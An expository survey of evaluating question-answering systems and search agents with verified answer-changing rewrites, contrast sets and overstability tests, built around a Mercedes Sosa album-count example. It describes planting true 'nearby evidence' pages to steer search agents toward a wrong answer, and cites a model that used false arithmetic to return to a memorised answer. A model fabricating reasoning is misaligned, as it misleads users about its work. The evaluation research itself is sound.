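# Measuring the robustness of question-answering systems with verified answer-changing question rewrites

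## What clean accuracy misses and what a changed question can show

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Some systems answer from what a language model learned in training, and some read a passage that comes with the question. Others, called search agents, are language models that search and read pages over several steps before answering. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. Each benchmark has an answer key, which lists the answers its makers recorded as correct and may contain mistakes because people compile it. The usual score is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test questions that a system answers correctly under normal conditions.

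A robust system keeps answering correctly when the question, or the material it reads, changes a little. Evaluators can measure one kind of robustness by lightly editing a test question so that a different answer becomes correct, then checking the system's answer. Such an edit is called an answer-changing rewrite, and it is verified once it has passed explicit checks on its clarity and on the original and new answers. These rewrites are useful because a system can reach high clean accuracy without doing what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

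### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system can answer correctly by matching a few surface cues and ignoring the rest of the question. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a neural network that answered questions about photographs. When asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very", and it gave the same answer when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical". It kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. Another network, which answered questions about tables, found the nation with the most gold medals partly by picking the first row, which was correct because the table happened to be in order of rank. These were small networks trained for one task, so their numbers are no guide to current language models. But the mechanism carries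 over, because a model can score well with a shortcut as long as the test set has few questions on which the shortcut fails.

A system may also have seen the test question, or the fact behind it, in its training data. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the passages from benchmarks that supply long passages to read. GPT-4o still matched the answer key exactly on 41% of questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Fang and colleagues call this memorisation, but a model can know a fact from Wikipedia without having seen the question. Either way, the model could answer these questions without doing the reading they were meant to test. *LogitTrace* (2025) reports a more suspicious case, in which a model produced the right answer and a full worked solution from a few keywords of the problem.

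Regularities in how people wrote a dataset can also help a model answer correctly without understanding the question. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common human falsehoods, and in its current form the model chooses between a true and a false answer. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer texts, including length, hedging and the number of negations, without giving it the questions. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and relied mostly on negation. They concede that a negative reply is often appropriate when a question is about a misconception, so the cue is not purely stylistic. But a classifier that has not read the question cannot be judging whether the answer is true. DROP, a reading benchmark heavy on counting and arithmetic,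 has a cruder regularity. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) that the most frequent answer to its "How many" questions is 2.

Clean accuracy counts all these answers as correct, because they are.

### One changed year

One question in GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, is how many studio albums the Argentine singer Mercedes Sosa published from 2000 to 2009, inclusive. The recorded answer is 3. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of search agents, uses a rewrite that starts the range in 2001, which changes the answer to 2. In the study's notation, the original question and answer are q and a, and the rewritten question and its answer are q' and b.

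The edit deliberately changes only one digit, leaving the singer, the kind of album, the end year and the form of the answer the same. Gardner and colleagues recommend small edits because they preserve any accidental cues in the original. If a shortcut led a system to 3 on q, the same shortcut still leads to 3 on q', even though the correct answer has changed.

Whether the answer changes here depends on the discography. The counts of 3 and 2 require *Misa Criolla* to date from 2000, as it does in a discography by the music writer Angel Romero. The other two albums are *Corazón Libre* (2005) and the double album *Cantora* (2009). Other listings date *Misa Criolla* to 1999 and count the two volumes of *Cantora* separately, which gives Sosa 3 albums in both ranges, so the edit doesn't change the answer. The full original question, which *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) reproduces, lets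 the solver use the 2022 version of English Wikipedia, so a careful checker would settle the count there. The pair works well enough as an illustration with the dating that gives 3 and 2.

### Two failures, and why paraphrases catch only one

A system is oversensitive if its answer changes when the meaning of the question has not. It is overstable if it keeps its answer when the meaning has changed and a different answer is required. Suppose a system correctly answers 3 to q. It is oversensitive if replacing "published" with "released" changes its answer to 4, and overstable if it still answers 3 to q'.

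By 2018, researchers were studying these failures together. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) divides its edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018), in *Are you tough enough?*, covered both with one standard, that a system should keep its answer until an edit changes the meaning. They tested three reading systems by swapping the most important word of each question. In "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" they replaced "people" with a synonym, "citizens", and separately with "those", a word whose numerical representation in the systems was close to that of "people". Antonyms, such as "victory" and "defeat", often have close representations too. All three systems returned the original answer slightly more often after the swap to a word with a close representation than after the swap to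 a synonym, by 2 to 5 percentage points, when they should have done so less often.

A paraphrase is an answer-preserving rewrite, so a is still correct and paraphrase tests can expose only oversensitivity. For example, suppose a system handles any wording but ignores the start year of a date range, and it correctly answers q with 3. It also answers every paraphrase of q with 3, so it passes however many paraphrases the evaluator writes. But q' differs from q only in the start year, so the system answers 3 again, which is now wrong. Whatever word a system ignores, only an edit that changes both that word and the correct answer can reveal the error.

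Fang and colleagues tested the same models on rephrased questions and on questions rewritten to contradict the originals. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 0.60 on HotpotQA and 0.63 when the questions were rephrased, so it looks robust to paraphrasing. But it still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradicting questions. Of the eight models that took both tests on HotpotQA, the three that held up best under rephrasing (Phi-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B) also repeated the old answer most often, at 34% to 40%. GPT-4o lost 12 points to rephrasing but repeated the old answer only 18% of the time.

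The exact rates may not be reliable. GPT-4o wrote the contradictory questions, and some of them had no answer, though the models could reply "I don't know". The passages were also unchanged and still contained the evidence for the old answer, so a model could just as easily repeat that answer because it read carelessly as because it remembered it.

The cause of an overstable answer is generally hard to determine. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) makes the natural assumption that a model that has memorised an answer will keep giving it after a small change of meaning, while a model that reasons will adapt. *ReverseMath* (2026) offers some support. It reversed mathematics problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes still gave the original answer, more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to have been in the training data.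 In one case the model derived the correct new answer, −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and used false arithmetic to get back to the original 20. But when *GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems, with people checking each change, models almost never returned the old answers. Overstability varies with the system and the benchmark, so an evaluator has to measure it.

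Work on image classifiers gives another reason to measure both failures. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined classifiers that other researchers had hardened against small, meaningless changes to an image. They found small changes that altered what human labellers saw in the image but, as the classifiers' design guaranteed, left the output the same. Hardening the classifiers against oversensitivity had made their overstability worse. It is an open question whether training on paraphrases does the same to a language model, but a paraphrase score alone would not reveal it.

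### Two uses of one rewrite

With the Sosa pair, an evaluator can ask q' instead of q and expect b. Having the answer to q also helps, because the two answers together show more than either does alone.

| Answer to q (correct: 3) | Answer to q' (correct: 2) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | The system followed the edit |
| 3 | 3 | Overstable: it kept the old answer |
| 3 | 4 | It changed its answer, but to a wrong one |
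| 2 | 2 | Right on q' only; always guessing 2 gives the same result |

The bottom row is a real possibility, given how often 2 is the answer to a "How many" question in DROP.

The evaluator can also keep the question q and change what the system, now a search agent, reads. The evaluator adds pages to the agent's search results that truthfully state that Sosa published 2 studio albums from 2001 to 2009. Such pages are nearby evidence, meaning documents that support b as the answer to q' and are placed where an agent working on q will find them. The correct answer to q is still a. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with the Sosa question, an agent built on GPT-5 mini returned 2. One built on Tongyi DeepResearch identified that the pages covered the shifted range, checked the album list against the range in q, and returned 3.

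| Answer to q without nearby evidence | Answer to q with nearby evidence (correct: 3) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | The agent kept to the question |
| 3 | 2 | It adopted the rewrite's answer |
| 3 | 4 | It went wrong without adopting the rewrite's answer |
| 4 | 2 | It was already wrong, and adopted the rewrite's answer |
| 4 | 3 | It recovered, perhaps with the help of the added pages |

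The share of runs with nearby evidence in which the agent answers q with b is the rewrite-answer adoption rate, or RAA.

Although 2 is the correct answer to q' and a wrong answer to q, the same lapse can cause errors in both tests. A system that ignores the start year will answer 3 to q'. If it is given q together with pages about 2001–2009, it is liable to answer 2, because it ignores the detail that distinguishes those pages from the ones it needs. Clean accuracy reveals little about this weakness. On one benchmark, two agents with clean accuracies of 69.3% and 74.3% lost 17.3 and 3.3 points respectively when nearby evidence was present.

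### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "let" and "lit". The pair shows that speakers of the language use that difference in sound to tell words apart. Gardner and colleagues, who trace the term to the linguist Kenneth Pike in 1946, applied the idea to benchmarks in general and extended the pair to a set. A contrast set groups an original test item with small edits of it that typically change the correct answer. For example, if a picture shows two chow dogs face to face, the statement that there are two dogs is true, and an edit might make it false by changing "two dogs" to "two cats" or "three dogs".

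Their definition treats every possible input as a point in a space, where d(x, x') is the distance between two inputs. For a test item x with correct answer y, the local decision boundary is the set of all pairs (x', y') with d(x, x') < ε, where y' is the correct answer to x' and ε is some small distance. "Boundary" usually means the dividing surface itself, but here it means the nearby points with their correct answers, which also works for text. A contrast set is any sample from these pairs, normally chosen so that y' differs from y. In the Sosa example, x is q, y is 3, and q' with its answer 2 is one of the nearby pairs.

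Possible test items can be pictured as points on a flat map, in two colours for two answers, with a winding border between the colours. The dataset's builders drew points from only some regions, where a straight line happens to separate the colours. The test points come from the same regions, so a system that has learned the straight line scores well. An evaluator can't sample the whole map, but can sample within a small circle around a test point, on both sides of the true border, where the straight line starts to fail. There is no good measure of distance between sentences, so Gardner and colleagues leave it to experts to judge what counts as close. Systems scored lower on the resulting contrast sets than on the original items in all ten of their datasets.

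They also define consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the system answers every question correctly, including the original. A system that always answers 2 gets q' right but still fails the Sosa set. Passing a set is weaker evidence than failing one because no one can write out all the neighbours of a question. For example, a system that responds correctly to the change from 2000 to 2001 may still be insensitive to the word "studio".

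An adversarial example is usually an input altered so that the system's output changes while the correct answer does not. Contrast sets are close to the reverse, because their edits change the correct answer. People write those edits without a model at hand, so that the set does not reflect one system's quirks. The term "adversarial" is also used for edits that change the correct answer and leave the output as it was, which Tramèr and colleagues and *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) both call "invariance-based adversarial examples". Planting nearby evidence is closer to an attack in the usual sense, since the question and its correct answer stay fixed while the added pages pull the output towards b, but it is unusual in that the pages can all be true.

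## Choosing the edit and writing the rewritten question

An evaluator who makes an answer-changing rewrite needs a new question q' and its correct answer b. Writing q' is usually easier than finding b. Anyone can change 2000 to 2001 in the Sosa question, but they need a discography to know that the answer becomes 2, or that it changes at all. The four main methods of making rewrites differ mostly in where they get b, but all require choosing an edit first.

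### What to change

The answer to a question usually depends on several details in it, such as a date, a relation or a qualifying word, and an edit can change any of them. Most of the examples in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The examples about the singers, the galleries and the population of Cunter come from *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021), and the example about the war comes from *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021).

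| Detail changed | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Date range | How many studio albums did Sosa publish from 2000 to 2009? (3) | How many from 2001 to 2009? (2) |
| Year | How many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024? (123) | How many in 2023? (108) |
| Relation | Who won the war between India and Pakistan? | Who started it? |
| Entity level | What is the check digit of the database number for Helotiales, an order of fungi? (3) | What is it for a particular family within Helotiales? (6) |
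| Requested attribute | In which episode of *True Detective* does a certain line appear? (Episode 3) | Who directed that episode? (Cary Joji Fukunaga) |
| Comparison direction | Which singer is younger, Shirley Manson or Jim Kerr? (Manson) | Which is older? (Kerr) |
| Qualifier | How many children did a certain Qing empress have? (3) | How many sons? (2) |
| Reasoning step added | Who fits a list of biographical clues? (Casey Means) | Who is that person's brother? (Calley Means) |
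| Reasoning step removed | How many adults live in Cunter, excluding seniors? | How many adults live in Cunter? |
| Final operation | Which of two galleries opened first? | How many years apart did they open? |

An evaluator who changes only the years in questions will learn little about how a system handles comparisons or qualifiers. Gardner and colleagues recommend labelling each edit with its type when writing it, so that the evaluator can later break down the errors by type. They did this for 100 edited items from DROP. A system built for that benchmark had an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, of 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step, 53.2 on questions with an inverted meaning and 47.3 on questions with reordered events. These gaps are rough estimates because there were only 25 to 38 items of each type, but a single average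 would have hidden them.

Negating a question takes only one word, but it often leaves the question without a single answer. One of Paranjape and colleagues' rewrites changes a question about which religion observes the sabbath to ask which religion does not, and many religions fit. Negation works better in multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, and changing "will" to "will not" makes the least plausible option correct. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGE* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 9% under this edit.

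### Whether the old method still works

An edit is method-preserving if the worked solution to q still solves q' after the solver puts in the new values, and method-breaking if the solver needs a different method. The mathematics benchmark MATH-Perturb sorts its edits this way, and the distinction applies equally well to factual questions.

To answer the original Sosa question, a solver lists her studio albums, keeps those from 2000 to 2009 and counts them. Changing 2000 to 2001 preserves this method. Asking instead how many years separate her first and last studio albums from that period is a method-breaking edit, because the solver needs the same list but has to subtract 2000 from 2009, which gives 9, rather than count. Some edits are harder to classify. If "older" replaces "younger", the solver compares the same two birth dates but picks the other person. It seems most natural to treat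 the direction as one more value and call the method preserved.

A method-preserving edit tests whether the system takes in the new value. It catches a system that has memorised the answer, but not one that has memorised a method for questions of that kind, because the method still works. A method-breaking edit can catch both. For example, a system that recognises a familiar question about Sosa's albums and starts counting will answer 3.

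In that example the wrong answer is also the original answer a, which makes the error easy to spot, but the two can differ. Suppose the rewrite asks for the number of years between her first and last albums and also moves the start of the range to 2001. The correct answer is now 4, from 2005 to 2009. A system that uses the new dates but still counts albums will answer 2, and an evaluator who checks only whether it repeated the 3 will not see that it was still counting albums. For method-breaking edits, it therefore helps to record what the old method would give on the new question.

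Method-breaking edits are not reliably harder. In Gardner and colleagues' sample from DROP, added reasoning steps caused the fewest errors. Geva and colleagues found that removing a step, which ought to make a question easier, lowered a specialised DROP system's F1 by almost 50 points. UnifiedQA, a system trained on many benchmarks, did at least as well on the shortened questions as on the originals. The specialised system may have done worse because it had learned fixed methods for answering its own benchmark's questions.

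If the evaluator plans to plant b as nearby evidence while asking the original question, an edit that changes the answer type gives the agent a clue that b is wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the question asked for ZIP codes and the planted pages gave 12103, a county code. GPT-5 mini noticed the mismatch and returned the correct ZIP code. A count for the wrong year gives no such clue. Zhang and colleagues tell their rewriting model to keep the answer type where possible.

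### Small edits with true premises

Small edits keep the original's accidental cues and also make errors easier to interpret. If a system answers q correctly but fails on q', and the two differ in one detail, that detail is the likely cause, whereas with three differences we can't tell which one caused the failure. A small edit is also more likely to test the skills the benchmark was designed to test. Gardner and colleagues warn against using contrast sets to introduce new challenges, since their purpose is to test the original skills more thoroughly. For planted evidence, q' must also be close enough to q that a search for one returns pages about the other.

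The number of constraints an edit changes is a better guide to its size than the number of words, because changing even a few words can greatly alter a question's meaning or difficulty. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) describes a prompt that has a language model replace exactly one word in a programming exercise, so that the exercise looks much the same but old solutions fail the tests. The prompt also requires the new word to introduce an advanced and obscure technical concept. A system could fail such an exercise because it doesn't know the concept, even if it took every word into account. The gallery edit, by contrast, rewrites most of the sentence but changes only one operation.

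Some researchers rewrite questions to make them harder. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite competition mathematics problems and rewarded it when the new problem was both correct and more difficult. They estimated difficulty from the answers of 35 language models. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.73% across 26 models. This method is useful for making a benchmark difficult again, but the drop in accuracy does not isolate robustness, because a model can follow the edit perfectly and still fail the harder problem.

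An edit can also leave a question with no answer. Paranjape and colleagues start from "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club" and point out that a reasonable-looking edit produces "Who captained the club in 2050?" That year is in the future, so there is no b. The right response is to reject the question, so an evaluator who includes it is testing whether the system notices false premises, which is useful but a different test. The risk is harder to see in "Who captained Richmond's women's team?", which works because Richmond has a women's team, a fact the question writer has to know. Similarly, replacing the numbers in a math problem by rule can leave it with no solution.

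### Writing by hand

Gardner and colleagues had experts do the rewriting, usually the people who had built the dataset. They recommend that the experts first list the skills the benchmark should test, then draw items from the test set, edit each one to target a skill on the list and work out the new answer. They prefer the dataset's creators to hired annotators because the creators know best which skills they meant to test.

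DROP pairs questions with Wikipedia paragraphs about American football games, census results and wars. The experts used three strategies.

- They added reasoning steps. Questions about football often required several, for example finding two touchdowns and subtracting their lengths, while questions about wars and censuses rarely did. The experts carried the pattern over.
- They inverted part of the meaning, changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", or asking which countries took part and not how many.
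- They changed the order of events in questions about which of two events happened first. They swapped the events in the question, swapped them in the passage, or exchanged their dates.

Exchanging the dates is the only change to event order that reverses the answer. The other two are useful because DROP's questions usually name events in the same order as the paragraph, so a system can do well by picking whichever event comes first. Swapping the order in which the events are mentioned stops this shortcut from working without changing the correct answer.

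Exchanging the dates edits the passage and not the question, and researchers have since automated this. *COFFEQA* (2026) has a language model pick a replacement answer of the same type, such as another person or another date, and then edit the passage as little as possible to support it. *CRiT-QA* (2026) does this for questions that take several lookups in a row. If the edit changes the answer to an early lookup, the next lookup is about that new answer, and so on to a new final answer. Both methods produce passages that are false about the real world. Such passages are acceptable for a system whose only source is the passage, but they don't suit a search agent, which may find the real fact elsewhere. They also can't supply nearby evidence, which has to be true.

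The experts edited without using a model, though Gardner and colleagues accept testing one on a few early edits to see which skills deserve attention.

For most datasets, an edit took 1 to 3 minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. On DROP, three people spent about 16 hours in total writing 947 new items based on 623 originals. Quoref, a reading benchmark about what pronouns and other expressions refer to, took about 35 hours for 700 items. Edits to a grammar dataset were the slowest, at 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the change the experts wanted and the experts had to redo part of the grammatical analysis each time.

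Experts can make any type of edit, so labour is the main limit on coverage. However, they can only test for weaknesses they think of. Careful writing also doesn't guarantee clear questions. When other researchers on the team answered Quoref items, they scored 95.2 on the originals and 88.4 on the edited versions.

Gardner and colleagues doubted in 2020 that software could take over this work. They reasoned that a program would usually have to be able to do the task already to find the answer to an edited question. The other three methods get around that problem in different ways.

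### Rules over a decomposed question

Geva and colleagues often avoid answering q' from scratch by deriving b from the answer they already have. Their method has four steps.

1. A trained language model breaks q into a numbered list of simple steps.
2. A program changes the list by a fixed rule.
3. A second trained model turns the new list back into an ordinary question, q'.
4. The program computes b, from a where the rule allows it and otherwise by answering the steps in turn.

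There are six types of edit.

| Edit | Example | How the program finds b |
|---|---|---|
| Append a yes/no step | "How many teams?" becomes "More than two teams?" | It compares a with the chosen number |
| Flip the comparison | "Younger" becomes "older" | It takes the other option named in the question |
| Replace the arithmetic | A difference becomes a sum, or the reverse | It finds the two numbers in the passage that produce a, and applies the other operation |
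| Replace the yes/no test | "Are both true?" becomes "Are neither true?" | If a is yes, b is no |
| Change the last step | A comparison becomes a subtraction | It answers the steps in turn |
| Remove a step | "Excluding seniors" disappears | It answers the steps in turn |

The rules that work from the original answer a can't always determine the new one. If the answer to "Are both true?" is no, one of the two statements may still be true, so the answer to "Are neither true?" could be yes or no. For the arithmetic edit, the program doesn't use its shortcut if several pairs of numbers in the passage could have produced a, or if a is below 10, because a small number may have come from counting.

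For example, the first model breaks the question "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" into three steps: (1) when Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded, (2) when Art Euphoric was founded, and (3) which of #1 and #2 came first. To flip the comparison, the program replaces "first" with "last" in step 3, and the second model writes a question asking which gallery was founded last. If a is Hughes-Donahue Gallery, b must be Art Euphoric because there are only two candidates, so the program can determine b without the dates.

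The program can instead change step 3 to the difference of #1 and #2. The second model then writes "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?" Knowing a is no longer enough, because a reading model has to find both dates in the passages, and the program subtracts them. If the dates were 1990 and 2002, b would be 12. This edit can also introduce a false premise. The steps specify only a difference, but the written question implies that Hughes-Donahue Gallery is older. If Art Euphoric were older, the same steps could produce a question with a false premise that still has a number as its answer.

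When the reading model fails, for example by returning a name where the next step needs a number, the program discards the result. It may still be able to derive a constraint on the new answer b, which can show that a system's answer is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. The answer to the new gallery question must be a number, so a system that names a gallery is wrong. A constraint can also set a bound. One question asks how many more native speakers Hindi has than Kannada, and its rewrite asks how many the two languages have in total. The total cannot be smaller than the difference, so any smaller answer is wrong. Geva and colleagues derived 3,323 constraints for DROP, about 9% of them for questions that had no complete rewrite.

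The method produced 61,231 rewrites from the 9,536 questions in DROP's development set, covering 63.5% of the questions. It covered 70.2% of HotpotQA and 45.1% of IIRC, a benchmark whose questions require information from linked articles and which was not used to train the two models. A person needed a median of 31 seconds to check a rewrite. That is two to six times faster than writing one by hand, which Gardner and colleagues report takes 1 to 3 minutes for most datasets, though Geva and colleagues put the speedup at roughly ten times.

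The many rewrites are also less varied than they look. About 92% of the DROP rewrites come from appending a yes/no step, and a system that guesses gets half of those right. Some rewrites are poorly worded, such as one that begins "If Kadeem Jack is a player in a league". On HotpotQA the step-by-step procedure supplied 62% of the answers, so the reading model's mistakes can end up in the answer key. Validity ranged from 55% for a changed last step on DROP to 98% for an appended yes/no step on the other two benchmarks. A fixed set of rules makes only the edits that someone programmed, and none of the six here would shift the dates in the Sosa question.

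### Finding the answer first

Paranjape and colleagues reverse the order in their method, Retrieve-Generate-Filter. They first find b in a real passage, then write a question that b answers.

The method first gives q to a system that searches Wikipedia and returns a ranked list of passages, each with a candidate answer. For the Richmond question, the correct answer a is Trent Cotchin. The list also contains near misses such as Jeff Hogg and Steve Morris, which the method keeps because they differ from a. A second model, trained on real search queries paired with passages and answers, receives each passage with the near miss marked and writes questions that the near miss would answer. For Hogg it produces "Who captained the team in 1994", and for Morris a question about the captain of the reserve team.

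The passages supply the facts that Richmond has a reserve team and that captains change, so nobody had to provide them separately. This makes the approach suitable for questions where a sensible edit depends on facts about the world. A search for the author of *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*, for instance, turns up the novel, the film and a battle in a similarly named mountain range, and each suggests a different rewrite. The approach is also unlikely to produce a question about the captain in 2050, because every question starts from someone a passage mentions.

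To filter the new questions, the method first has six reading models answer each one from its passage, and keeps the question if at least five return the intended answer b. Then, for each original question, it selects the remaining question that differs from the original by the fewest words. Closeness depends on this selection because the question-writing model isn't constrained to stay near the original. For example, one unselected rewrite of the Richmond question asks whom someone called Graham "negated" in last year's grand final.

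About half of the changes alter the thing the question is about, for example from a club to its reserve team. Another 30% alter what the question asks about it, for example from "won" to "started". Roughly 13% expand, shorten or disambiguate the question, and only 1% are negations.

Paranjape and colleagues ran the method at scale, making one rewrite for each of about 90,000 training questions, mainly to use as extra training data. The main fault is wrong answers, and about a quarter of the examples were still incorrect after filtering. Some questions make no sense or break off halfway. Others have an answer of the right type but name the wrong person. For a question about who played the mother in the sitcom *Mister Peepers*, the answer given is Ann Sheridan, although according to the passage Ruth McDevitt played her and Sheridan co-starred in another series. Such errors can survive filtering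 because the six reading models were trained on the same data and can make the same mistake.

The method also relaxes the rule against having a model in the loop, since the near misses come from one particular search system's errors. This may be an advantage for testing search agents, because a search for q returns these answers.

Replacing the question-writing model with a larger language model reduces the errors. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) kept the retrieval step and gave a language model the new passage, with the original question and answer as an example. Some models did better when they wrote the new question and answer together, and others did better when they wrote the question first and answered it separately. Each model got up to three tries. In samples of 50, fewer than 5% of the examples from the two best models were faulty, compared with about 20% for Retrieve-Generate-Filter.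 But the new questions were further from the originals. Sachdeva and colleagues wanted this variety for training, but an evaluator who needs close pairs would have to filter out the questions that differ too much.

*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) takes the retrieval-first idea further by dropping the original question. Its agents gather recent facts from the live web and build new, difficult questions from them. This helps against memorised answers but leaves no pair of original and rewritten questions to compare.

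### A language model with repair

The three methods described so far suit questions that a short passage can answer. Benchmarks for search agents contain long questions with many clues, often without a passage. Zhang and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5.4, propose the edit and supply b, and they return failed drafts to the model.

For each question the model receives q, a, the topic and the type of answer. It first proposes three edit plans, drawn from seven families:

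- argument reversal, which would turn "whom did she defeat?" into "who defeated her?"
- attribute pivots, which keep the clues and ask for something else, such as the director of an episode and not its number
- scope narrowing, from children to sons
- compositional relation chains, from a person to that person's brother
- qualifier flips, such as "first" to "last"
- off-by-one shifts, from 2024 to 2023
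- presupposition edits, which change something the question takes for granted.

Zhang and colleagues name these families without defining them, so their boundaries are imprecise. If fewer than three families suit the question, the model fills the remaining places with neighbouring items of another kind, such as an adjacent date or a related entity.

A generator then turns each plan into a question. Its instructions are to make one change of meaning, to keep the rest of the wording, the entities and the answer type as far as possible, and to find a new answer that is a public fact with its own support. It returns the question, the answer, an explanation of the edit and a short justification of the answer. The pipeline throws out several kinds of draft:

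- answers that are placeholders, that merely negate something, or that contain citations or web addresses
- questions that ask the system to read out an answer already visible in the text
- edits that rule out a without putting another supported answer in its place.

The last rule prevents a common way of cheating, which is to exclude the original answer by name. "Which captain other than Trent Cotchin?" does this, but it leaves dozens of other possible answers.

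When a draft fails, the generator gets a specific reason and tries again. For example, if the plan for the Sosa question is to shift a date, the first draft might start the range in 1999. If she released no studio album that year, the answer is still 3, and the feedback is that the answer did not change. The next draft starts in 2001 and gives 2. If a later plan leads to a range starting in 2002, the answer is again 2, and the pipeline can reject the draft for repeating an earlier answer. Other reasons for rejection include an unsupported answer, an ambiguous question and an original answer that is still correct. With up to three plans per question and three attempts per plan, the pipeline writes at most nine drafts for a question and accepts at most three. A verifier decides which drafts pass in a separate check.

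This method can handle questions that the others can't, such as one that identifies a video game company from half a dozen indirect clues. Zhang and colleagues used it on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They don't report what it cost or how often all nine drafts failed, so its coverage is unknown. Its main weakness is that b depends on the model's knowledge, which may be wrong. Human checkers confirmed b for 34 of 40 sampled rewrites. GPT-5.4 was both generator and verifier, so the same error in its knowledge could lead it to produce a wrong b and then accept it.

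### Cheaper and more careful generation

Prompting a large model and discarding its failures can be wasteful. In an earlier project that rewrote HellaSwag, only 46% of the candidates passed quality control. Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the large model with two small ones of 0.6 billion parameters each. They trained one on human verdicts from the earlier project to judge rewrites, and the other to write them, with the judge's approval as its reward. The judge accepted 91.8% of the writer's output, and people accepted 86.6% of a sample of 350. The human figure is more reliable because the writer was trained to get the judge's approval.

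Edits that change a question's answer are harder to automate than edits that preserve it. When the small model reworded a question without changing its answer, 98.75% of its attempts passed. When it changed the scene so that a different option became correct, only 56% succeeded, compared with 46% for a large model working from prompts. In one successful case, the original question describes three founders who want to sell shares to the public and so should form a corporation. In the rewrite, they decide that a partnership with limited liability matters more, which changes the correct option.

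Li, Wang and colleagues put their cost at about $284, compared with $7,064 for the human annotation in the earlier project. This comparison favors their method, because their judge learned from the data that the $7,064 had paid for. An evaluator with a new kind of question would first have to collect similar human verdicts. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions.

It can also help to control the order in which the model writes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to write the new question without answer options, then work out the answer, and only then add the options. Otherwise the model might settle on a convenient "correct" option before solving the problem. The prompt also bans openings such as "If the X had instead…", which make sense only to a reader who has seen the original question.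 Every rewrite needs to stand alone because the system under test won't see the original.

### Choosing a method

Which method to use depends mainly on the questions. Rules work well for comparisons and arithmetic over a supplied passage, where b often follows from a. Retrieval is better for short factual questions with many close neighbours. A language model is the practical choice for long questions with no passage, and finding a source for b before accepting the draft would address its main weakness. Writing by hand is reasonable for a few hundred items, particularly when the evaluator wants to test a specific skill.

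| Method | Where b comes from | Cost | Coverage | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (Gardner and colleagues) | An expert works it out | 1–3 minutes an item for most datasets | Any type of edit; about 1,000 items in a person-week | Weaknesses nobody thought to test; some unclear questions |
| Rules (Geva and colleagues) | The original answer, or the passage read step by step | No writing; 31 seconds to check an item | 45–70% of questions; six types of edit | Clumsy wording; too many yes/no questions; reading errors |
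| Retrieval first (Paranjape and colleagues) | A near miss in a retrieved passage | No writing, but several trained models | About 90,000 questions; whatever edits the passages suggest | Wrong answers; incomplete questions; drift from the original |
| Language model with repair (Zhang and colleagues) | The model proposes it and a verifier checks it | Up to nine drafts a question; price unknown | 100 questions from each of four benchmarks; share of failures unknown | Unsupported answers; errors that writer and verifier share |

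## Checking that the rewrite is sound

A draft rewrite depends on claims about two questions and two answers, and any of these claims may be false. Checking five conditions one at a time is worthwhile because a rewrite that fails one can still be useful.

- q' has one definite answer. If the Sosa rewrite loses the word "studio", careful solvers will disagree about whether live albums and compilations count. When the condition holds, the evaluator can mark every other answer wrong.
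- b is correct for q'. The rewrite about *Mister Peepers* by Paranjape and colleagues fails here, because Ann Sheridan did not play the mother. When the condition holds, the evaluator can credit a system that answers b, and pages that give b as the answer to q' are true.
- a is not correct for q'. Changing "children" to "sons" achieves nothing if the empress had only sons. When the condition holds, a system that answers q' with a has made an error.
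- b is not correct for q. Suppose q asks where Sosa was born, with the recorded answer Argentina, and q' asks for the city, which is San Miguel de Tucumán. An agent that names the city in reply to q is right. When the condition holds, an agent that answers q with b has made an error.
- q' stays close to q. A rewrite about another singer's live albums in the 1980s could meet the other four conditions, but a failure on it would be hard to trace to one detail. Closeness has no bearing on which answers are right.

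### Ruling an answer out

It is often easier to show that an answer is wrong than to find the right one. Suppose one report gives the University of Hong Kong's new academic staff in 2023 as 108 and another gives 110. The evaluator can't tell which figure is correct, and so can't mark either one right or wrong. But the evaluator can mark a system wrong for answering 123, the number for 2024, because neither report gives that figure for 2023.

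The same reasoning applies when the agent gets the original question and reads planted pages. If the evaluator knows that 108 is wrong for 2024, an agent that answers 108 has made a mistake, even if the evaluator has some doubt about 123.

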